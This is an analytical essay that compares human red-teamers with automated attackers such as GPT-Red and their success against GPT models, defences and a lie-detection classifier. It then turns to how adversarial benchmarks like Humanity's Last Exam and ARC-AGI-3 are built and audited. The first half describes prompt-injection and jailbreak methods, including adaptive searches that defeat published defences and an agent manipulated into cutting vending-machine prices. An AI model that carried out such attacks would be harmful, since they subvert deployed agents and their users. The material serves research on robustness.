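People broke GPT-5.1 in far more than 13% of the scenarios, according to the contest's own data. Dziemian and colleagues kept up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, and their collection includes 109 against GPT-5.1. Twelve scenarios could supply at most 108, so people must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 13 scenarios. That is at least 35% of the 37 scenarios in the contest's main results. The true share is probably higher, because GPT-5.1 joined only for the last wave of the contest. If that wave had 20 scenarios, for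 example, people broke GPT-5.1 in at least 65% of them.

The 13% is most likely the share of individual human attacks that worked when OpenAI tried them on GPT-5.1. This interpretation fits the paper's account of the test, in which the researchers removed the human attack from each item and had a model write a new one. It also fits the result for GPT-5.5, which roughly matched people when it wrote a single attack without testing it first. The 13% is not a rate per attempt, since no model in the contest had a rate above 8.5%.

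People probably wrote most of those attacks for other models, and attacks that beat weak models often fail against stronger ones. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the GPT model each had originally beaten, at least half worked again, so a set written entirely against GPT-5.1 should have succeeded well over 13% of the time. Gray Swan gives each developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. In the curated collection, OpenAI's share would be 1,229 attacks: 109 written against GPT-5.1, 163 against GPT-5 and 957 against open-weight models.

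If this reading is correct, OpenAI compared attacks that GPT-Red tailored to GPT-5.1 with attacks that people had mostly tailored to something else. If the 84% is a share of scenarios, as the announcement says, the comparable human figure is at least 35%. GPT-Red probably still did better than the human red-teamers, but by much less than the headline suggests.

### What each side had to work with

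Even with the same counting rule, the two sides would have worked under very different conditions.

| | Contestants | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the target | As many as they liked, spread over 13 models | A limited number per attack, all to the assigned target |
| Feedback | The agent's response, and a verdict only after submitting | The agent's actions, verdicts from judging models, and often the probability that the target gave to each piece of text |
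| Knowledge of the target | Model names hidden | Trained against OpenAI models, including more robust ones than GPT-5.1 |
| Computing power | Whatever they had at home | A training run on the scale of a commercial model's |
| Time | One wave of a three-week contest | Long training beforehand, then as long as its queries lasted |
| Motive | A share of $40,000, with easier models to attack instead | A reward only for breaking the assigned target |

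GPT-5.5 had no special training as an attacker, but its success rate rose substantially once it could test its attacks on the target, so part of GPT-Red's lead over humans comes from access to the target rather than from its training. In another experiment, Wallace and colleagues gave a model the same number of queries either as separate attempts or as a sequence in which it could learn from each failure. The sequence worked better, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. Contestants could also learn from failure, but mostly about the model they had chosen to attack.

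Incentives probably mattered too. GPT-5.1 drew fewer attempts than any other model in the contest, partly because it arrived late. A contestant who wanted a prize had little reason to spend the last days on a new and fairly robust target, while GPT-Red had no other way to earn a reward.

OpenAI's copy of the contest may also have used different rules. In the original, GPT-5.1 ran without reasoning, and contestants usually had to keep the agent from revealing the attack to its user. Turning reasoning on might have made GPT-Red's task harder than the contestants', while dropping the concealment requirement would have made it easier.

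Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything. People may, for example, think of scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red has not considered. They could not show this in the test, because it fixed both the harmful goal and where the attack had to go. A red-teamer examining a real product has to decide where to look, which may well be the harder part of the job. GPT-Red has also had less training on images, attacks spread over several messages and jailbreaks.

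Some evidence suggests that GPT-Red and human red-teamers find similar attacks. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a new class of direct prompt injection. Contestants in the Arena were already using a strategy of the same name in late 2025. It had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues catalogued, at 4.3% of attempts. People and models may have found it independently at about the same time.

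GPT-Red has also succeeded outside a benchmark, against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the agent, a simulation to practise on and three goals, such as cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. It achieved all three against the real agent. No people attempted the same task under the same conditions, so the trial doesn't show whether GPT-Red attacks a working product better than a person would.

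### An earlier contest that people won

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported the opposite result in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some defences added instructions to the prompt, some retrained the model, and others used a second model to screen for attacks. Most of their developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing with stored attacks or automated attackers that had little computing power.

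Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and raised the success rate above 90% for most defences. Against two defences that reword the prompt, for example, stored attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The search repeatedly tested attacks and used a language model to revise the most promising ones.

More than 500 people attacked some of the same defences in an online contest. On selected scenarios and defences that both attacked, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants collectively succeeded every time. The study concluded that developers could not yet rely on automated methods alone to find every weakness.

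A perfect collective score does not show that a typical participant was better than the search, because a large group can succeed even when nearly everyone in it fails. If each of 500 people independently has only a 1% chance of breaking a given defence, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%.

Nasr and colleagues give several other reasons for caution:

- People differ in skill, and testing with large numbers of them is expensive.
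- The contestants had limited information about the systems they attacked and little feedback. Against the screening models, by contrast, the search could see how confident the screen was that each attempt was an attack.
- The defences had no common test. The researchers mostly reused each team's own, and they warn that the resulting rates may not be comparable from one defence to the next.
- For each defence, they chose the method that they expected to work best, so the published rates do not rank the methods.

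The main results also give success rates for the automated attacks but counts of successes for the human attacks on individual defences, such as 265 against one prompt-rewording defence and 178 against the other. The counts can't be compared with the rates unless we know how many attempts people made.

The search succeeded more often when it was given information about the defence. One defence runs the model a second time with a harmless request, to check whether the data it reads are driving its actions. Against this defence, the search succeeded 76% of the time without details of how the method worked and 95% of the time with full details. The same details might help a human attacker just as much, so the researchers recommend that companies disclose their defences to the red-teamers they hire.

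Much of the reversal between October 2025 and July 2026 may therefore come from how successes were counted. The first study credited people with a success if anyone in the crowd succeeded, while the second appears to have averaged over single human attacks. The first method raises people's score against GPT-5.1 from 13% to at least 35%. But automated attackers also improved, since GPT-Red outperformed GPT-5.5 under the same conditions. In a separate test of ten tasks against a coding agent, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy tasks, but only GPT-Red kept finding attacks on the harder ones.

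On this evidence, a trained automated attacker is now probably better than most individual red-teamers when it has a fixed goal, a fixed place to attack and a target it can query. It is still unknown whether it is also better than a few hundred people who share a target and a strong reason to break it, because nobody has published a comparison that counts both sides in the same way.

### Ten tries for each side

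The lie-detection experiment comes much closer to a fair comparison. Pfründer and colleagues gave people and Llama 3.3 the same instructions, the same limit of ten tries and the same feedback, including the classifier's confidence in each verdict.

Llama and people had almost the same overall success rate, but Llama needed fewer tries to reach its largest effect on the classifier's confidence, averaging about 3.0 against 4.5 for people. The researchers had predicted that people would be more efficient. Most of the difference came from false stories (2.4 tries against 4.2), and the difference on true stories was not statistically significant.

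People look like the stronger attackers on a second measure, which is how often the classifier rates a randomly chosen true story as more truthful than a randomly chosen false one. It did so 86% of the time before any attack, 77% after Llama's rewrites, and 59%, close to guessing, after people's. Llama made nearly everything look truthful, but its rewrites of true stories still tended to look more truthful than its rewrites of false ones. The classifier's owner could therefore undo part of the damage by requiring a higher score before accepting a story as true. This would help much less against people's rewrites, which left the classifier less able to rank true stories above false ones.

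The success rates exclude many attacks. Pfründer and colleagues began with rewrites from 330 human attackers and a matching set from Llama. They removed 37 people who had failed attention checks, and 52 of Llama's attacks because a rewrite was too short. They also removed the 70 human attacks that independent readers judged least faithful to the original story, but none of Llama's on those grounds. If we count the faulty rewrites as failures instead, the overall rates fall from 52% to about 40% for people and from 54% to about 45% for Llama. Llama still has the higher overall rate, but the recount shows that people more often fooled the classifier, or tried to, by changing what the story said.

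The human attackers were ordinary members of an online panel earning £9 an hour. Llama 3.3 is an old model with no training in attacking classifiers, and the researchers chose it because it did best among three open models. Expert human attackers, or a model trained for the task, might do much better.

### GPT-5.6 after training on GPT-Red's attacks

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to make its own products more robust, and used its attacks to help train GPT-5.6. It then reran the stored human attacks from the Arena on the new model, and all of them failed. The software recorded one success, but a person checked it and found a grading error.

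GPT-Red also attacked GPT-5.6 in the Arena's scenarios, and its average success rate per attempt was below 4%. This is stronger evidence than the replay, because GPT-Red could adapt to the new model. But GPT-5.6 had learned from GPT-Red's earlier attacks, so a person with a different style might do better. The 4% may not be directly comparable to the earlier 84%, which could be a share of scenarios rather than attempts.

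OpenAI reports that the largest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's attempts when the attack was typed directly into the chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports higher failure rates for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, as the Arena's attacks did.

Results were weaker on harder tests. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back whole types of task from training, including all agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each of these tests and 89% in the best. Grading errors account for some of the attacks counted as successful. Training on GPT-Red's attacks evidently carried over to new attacks and settings, though far from completely.

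None of these tests had people write new attacks against GPT-5.6. The closest is Hazard Hunt, where contestants occasionally broke even the hardest target, a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

### An outside benchmark that showed no gain

GPT-5.6 did much less well in another company's test, which Schneier quotes. Attackers broke GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5. The two less capable versions of GPT-5.6 did worse, at 30.4% and 43.9%.

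These figures come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5. The benchmark has 28 scenarios from a later Gray Swan contest, held in early 2026. Anthropic selected 1,130 of the contestants' attacks because they worked on many different models. It tested its own models without extra safeguards, but it tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have included extra safeguards.

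Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 is ten times as robust as Sol calls for caution because Anthropic competes with OpenAI. This is less of a concern for the comparison between the two OpenAI models, because the same team tested both on the same attacks. Any extra safeguards on OpenAI's service would have made its models look more robust than they are.

The two companies' results can both be right. OpenAI replayed attacks from late 2025, which had beaten models up to GPT-5.1. Anthropic replayed newer attacks, chosen for how widely they worked. GPT-5.6 could resist every older attack and still be vulnerable to the newer ones. GPT-5.5 had also trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, so the comparison measures the benefit of the final version rather than of the whole approach, and that benefit was almost zero on this benchmark.

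The 20% also conceals large differences between scenarios. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

1 − (1 − 0.031)^15 ≈ 38%

The reported figure is about half that, which fits a target that is weak in some scenarios and robust in others. For example, the numbers would be about right if attacks succeeded 14% of the time in six of the 28 scenarios and never in the others. In that case, an attacker who could choose among Sol's weak scenarios would do far better than 20%, while one who needed a particular action in a robust scenario would always fail.

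The same system card reports tests with both an automated attacker and professional red-teamers, although in different settings. In coding tasks, Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, succeeded in 0.45% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5. In web browsing, the red-teamers' attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against the same model, and broke it in 71 of 129 scenarios. Much of this gap probably comes from a weakness in how Mythos 5 handles web pages rather than from the red-teamers' skill, because against Claude Sonnet 5 the rates were 0.31% for Shade and 0.93% for the red-teamers. When Anthropic switched on its strongest safeguards for browsing, none of the red-teamers' attacks worked on either model.

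## Experts writing questions that frontier models cannot answer

Benchmark builders, unlike red-teamers, want questions that a model gets wrong. By 2024 the leading models could answer questions on most academic subjects better than a typical crowdworker, so benchmark builders turned to researchers and professors and offered them far more money.

The best-known example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built it with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They collected the questions from nearly 1,000 specialists (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025).

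### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

A contributor entered a question, its answer and an explanation on a website, which immediately tried the question on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. If the models could answer it, the website rejected it. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models could not answer. Reviewers with graduate degrees suggested improvements to these questions, which then went to the organisers for approval.

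Contributors therefore made about 5.4 attempts for each question the models failed to answer. Crowdworkers in the first round of Adversarial NLI wrote about 5.5 statements per verified error, so specialists in 2024 did roughly as well against the best models as untrained people had done against BERT five years earlier. The comparison is loose, because several models had to fail each exam question, and nobody had yet checked the 13,000 questions they failed. Contributors made 28 attempts for each question in the final exam.

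The prize pool was $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. That averages $200 per question in the exam, about 200 times the cost Kiela and colleagues gave for an adversarial language-inference example. Most accepted questions earned no money, but their writers could become co-authors of the paper.

The first models to take the exam scored between 2.7% (GPT-4o) and 13.4% (o3-mini). By September 2026, with tools such as web search, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. These scores depend a good deal on how the tester runs the exam. OpenAI lists Claude Fable 5 at 63.8%, while the independent tester Artificial Analysis lists it at 55.5% on its *Humanity's Last Exam* page.

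### Thirty mathematicians and o4-mini

Mathematics gives a better idea of how much expert time a hard question now takes. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had already collected about 300 unpublished problems for its FrontierMath benchmark. According to Math Scholar's *New AI stuns mathematicians with its problem-solving skill*, most models solved less than 2% of them, but OpenAI's o4-mini did much better. Epoch therefore began a fourth tier of problems that would be hard even for professional mathematicians, and finished it at a meeting in Berkeley on 17 and 18 May 2025. Epoch's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* describes the aim as research-level problems "resistant to foreseeable AI".

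Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports that thirty mathematicians attended the meeting. Live Science's reprint, *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting*, gives the reward as $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini could not solve. Participants signed a nondisclosure agreement and discussed the problems only on the messaging app Signal, in case a language model scanned their email and later trained on it.

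The participants found ten problems that the model could not solve. Thirty people working for two days is 60 days of work, or about six days per problem, and at the advertised rate the ten would have cost $75,000. Published timings for this kind of writing are rare, and this estimate is rough. It could be too low, because Epoch AI expected participants to prepare a problem in advance, or too high, because they also spent part of the weekend discussing the future of mathematics. By comparison, crowdworkers in 2019 took around five minutes per verified example.

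o4-mini surprised several participants. Ken Ono, a number theorist who helped lead the meeting, told Scientific American that he had given it an open question suitable for a doctoral student. The model looked up the relevant literature, tried a simpler version of the question, and then produced a correct solution in about ten minutes. Yang-Hui He, another mathematician there, called the model's confident way of stating everything "proof by intimidation" and worried that people would trust such answers too readily.

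The headlines about mathematicians being outsmarted overstated the results. The mathematicians did find problems the model couldn't solve, and FrontierMath doesn't ask for proofs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a model submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number. A model can therefore get full credit for a correct answer it reached through an incomplete argument. Writers need problems whose answers are hard to guess as well as hard to derive, which excludes much of what mathematicians work on.

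Even so, the problems did not stay hard for long. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised fourth tier in September 2026, sixteen months after the meeting. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which might raise doubts about that score, but Claude Fable 5.1, from a company without that access, also did well, scoring 87.8%.

### When the answer key is wrong

Crowdworkers could check each other's labels in Adversarial NLI, but very few people can check a research-level question, and those who can may need hours. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam did not have to verify a writer's full explanation if that would take more than five minutes. The prizes added to the problem, because a contributor whose own answer was wrong appeared to have beaten the models.

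The label-error calculation for Adversarial NLI showed that writers' mistakes make up a growing share of models' apparent errors as the models improve. Once a model knows as much as the writer, their disagreement is no longer good evidence that the model is wrong.

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, noticed the problem when it tried one of its tools on the exam. It then used human experts and its software to check the text-only chemistry and biology questions. In July 2025 it reported that 29% (±3.7 points) of them had answers that conflicted directly with published research.

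One question is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a few atoms, each lasting less than a millisecond. FutureHouse's reviewers objected that chemists expect oganesson to be a reactive solid, which would make it neither noble nor a gas. A model that answered radon would be marked wrong, even though radon is the better answer.

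FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Phan and colleagues responded by having experts review the exam again. These experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. When a single expert decided, the 18% rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. Much of the gap between the two audits therefore comes from how many experts must object before an answer counts as wrong. The organisers also started HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that they can keep correcting.

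Researchers were still finding errors in the exam in 2026. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason about physics, began by reviewing 99 of the exam's questions to check that their answers were reliable. In 16 of them, the official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. While labelling the models' solutions, the researchers dropped another 11 questions, some because they were inconsistent. Three described an imaginary universe too loosely to have a single answer.

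The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers all 2,500 questions. It combined outside experts, internal reviewers and several leading models, and each model tried every question eight times. The team accepted 668 questions (27%) as published and revised 1,143 (46%). They could not settle the remaining 689 (28%), which needed rarer expertise, relied on unstated assumptions or divided the experts.

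These numbers don't mean that 73% of the exam is wrong. Eight models gained an average of 7 to 10 percentage points on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had contained an error. If the gains came only from those questions, and the scores before and after the revision covered the same set, errors affected about 18% to 33% of the questions.

That estimate may be a little high. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and they used models both to find suspicious answers and to suggest repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but an expert who has seen several models agree on an answer may trust it too much. If so, some revisions brought the answer key closer to the models' answers without making it more accurate. This is hard to avoid because, on a question few people can answer, agreement among strong models is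 some of the best available evidence that the key is wrong.

Errors in the answer key also limit the score a model can earn by answering correctly. If 15.4% of the key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly would score about 85%. Claude Fable 5.1's score of 65.0% would then mean that it got about 77% of the questions with correct keyed answers right, and errors in the key would explain 44% of its apparent mistakes. A score far above 85% would be a reason to suspect that a model had memorised the key, including its errors.

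### Questions chosen because particular models fail them

Even with a corrected answer key, the exam is biased by its selection of questions that a particular group of models got wrong. Suppose models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and B also misses 100 of the 200 questions that A misses. On a benchmark made of A's 200 failures, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, although the two are equally accurate on the full set. Filtering against B instead would reverse the ranking.

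Phang, Chen and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used a method called AFLite to remove the easy questions from existing test sets. AFLite repeatedly trains simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of the questions, then drops the questions that the classifiers most often get right. The researchers repeated the filtering with 18 models, which they called adversary models.

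Stronger adversary models produced harder tests, but the choice of adversary also changed the ranking of the tested models, sometimes by a lot. The filter kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human labellers had disagreed, so comparisons between models came to depend on the most debatable labels. In smaller experiments on Adversarial NLI and the questions from *Beat the AI*, scores also fell more for the model that people had written against than for the others. Bowman, one of the researchers, had made a similar argument in a keynote.

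The first scores on Humanity's Last Exam may also understate the ability of the models used to select its questions. OpenAI's o1, which was one of those models, scored 8.0%, while DeepSeek-R1, which was not, scored 8.5%. This doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1 was better, because o1 might well have scored higher on questions chosen another way. Even the lowest scores were above zero, partly because a model's answers vary between runs, so it sometimes correctly answers a question it failed during selection.

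The distortion is probably small for the models of 2026, since none of them was used to select the questions. It would return if the organisers replaced old questions with new ones that had to stump, say, GPT-6.2 Astra but not Claude Fable 5.2. Requiring every leading model to fail would be fairer but would leave a larger share of faulty questions, because every good model will fail a question whose official answer is wrong.

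### Questions that people get right

Benchmark builders can separate hard questions from faulty ones by giving them to people too. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) proposes AdvScore, a measure that is high when skilled people answer a question correctly and skilled models do not. It rates questions after people have written them, so benchmark builders can use it to reward good writers or to decide when an old test is no longer useful.

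The measure builds on item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of a question and the skill of the people answering it from the same set of results. The chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ × (skill − difficulty)))

where γ, the question's discriminability, is how strongly the result depends on skill. If a question has a difficulty of 0.5 and a γ of 2, someone with a skill of 1 has a 73% chance of answering it, and a model with a skill of 0 has a 27% chance. The margin between them is 46 points. For an ambiguous question such as "What is a capital of Georgia?", which could mean Atlanta or Tbilisi, γ is close to zero. Skill then makes almost no difference, and the margin disappears.

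AdvScore adjusts the margin in two ways:

AdvScore = margin / (1 + expert disagreement) × (1 + discriminability bonus)

The first adjustment lowers the score of questions on which the best human players differ, and the second raises the score of questions that separate strong players from weak ones. A wrong answer key doesn't raise a question's score, because people who know the subject lose the point too.

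Sung and colleagues tested the measure on AdvQA, their own trivia dataset, and on three older ones. Trivia experts wrote 399 questions for AdvQA while software showed them how several models responded. Editors and rival players then removed the poor questions, leaving 182. The table gives the results for models released up to 2024. A negative score means the questions were easier for models than for people.

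| Dataset | Margin | Expert disagreement | Discriminability bonus | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

The correction for disagreement changed scores very little, by only about a tenth even for Bamboogle, the most disputed dataset. The human answers and the editors who threw out more than half of the questions probably did more to keep out faulty ones.

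The human-written questions in older datasets also quickly became less effective against newer models. TrickMe had the highest score against the models of 2020, but its score fell sharply over the next four years. FM2 and Bamboogle had been easier for models than for people since 2022. AdvQA declined least, although its writers practised on DistilBERT and T5, which were already weak models in 2023. Its best questions required everyday knowledge and several steps of reasoning. One asks which play is left when you subtract four from the group to which Barnard and Smith belong. Barnard and Smith are two of the American women's colleges known as the Seven Sisters, so the answer is *Three Sisters*.

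AdvScore is hard to apply to an exam for specialists. AdvQA needed 1,839 human answers for 182 questions, or about ten each, and most came from ordinary crowdworkers. At the same rate, Humanity's Last Exam would need about 25,000 answers from people who know each question's narrow topic. For some questions, the only such person may be the person who wrote it. A benchmark builder who wants proof that people can do the task therefore has to choose one that many people can do.

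### Puzzles without an answer key

ARC-AGI-3, which the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, takes this approach. It consists of small interactive games without instructions. Players have to experiment to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then apply what they learned to harder levels. The games require no specialist knowledge. The foundation's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, reports that people could solve every game, while the leading models scored below 1%.

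This design avoids most of the problems with expert questions. The game itself determines whether a player has completed a level, so there is no separate answer that could be wrong. Since human players have also shown that each game is solvable, a model's failure can't be blamed on a faulty game. The design also needs fewer new ideas, because one good idea about what models can't do supplied a whole collection of games, whereas writers for Humanity's Last Exam had to beat the models again with each question.

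The benchmark didn't stay difficult for long. In OpenAI's September 2026 comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation said Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

Part of the jump came from the setup, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. OpenAI ran Astra on its own version, which changed two settings to match ordinary use more closely. OpenAI says the changes were not aimed at this test. In November, ARC Prize verified that the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models but 70.3% on the standard one. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

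The standard setup is fairer for comparing models, and under it the games are not yet solved. The best reasonable setup is a better guide to whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game at all, because a failure that disappears when someone changes two settings is weak evidence about the model's ability. The setup alone changes the score by 30 points, which is more than most differences between leading models on other tests.

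The next table compares how long the three designs lasted.

| Test | Early result | Best result in OpenAI's September 2026 comparison | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2.7% to 13.4%, early 2025 | 65.0%, with tools | About 20 months |
| FrontierMath, fourth tier | Ten new problems unsolved by o4-mini, May 2025 | 97.6%, revised version | 16 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1%, March 2026 | 99.9%, adapted setup | About 6 months |

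Lasting longest does not show that Humanity's Last Exam had the best design. Roughly one in six of its answers is disputed, so even a model that answered every question correctly would not close all of the remaining gap. Its questions also have little in common, so learning to answer one helps a model little with the next, and scores rise gradually. The games in ARC-AGI-3 all test much the same ability, which made them cheap to produce in quantity but also meant that nearly all of them became easy together once a model had that ability.

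A new kind of task can therefore produce very low scores again when single questions no longer do, but judging by ARC-AGI-3, those scores may stay low for only half a year. ARC-AGI-3 is only one case, and it attracted a lot of attention from developers, so a less famous test might last longer. Tests of longer practical work still leave more room for improvement, though that room is shrinking too. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which OpenAI lists under computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 18.1%.
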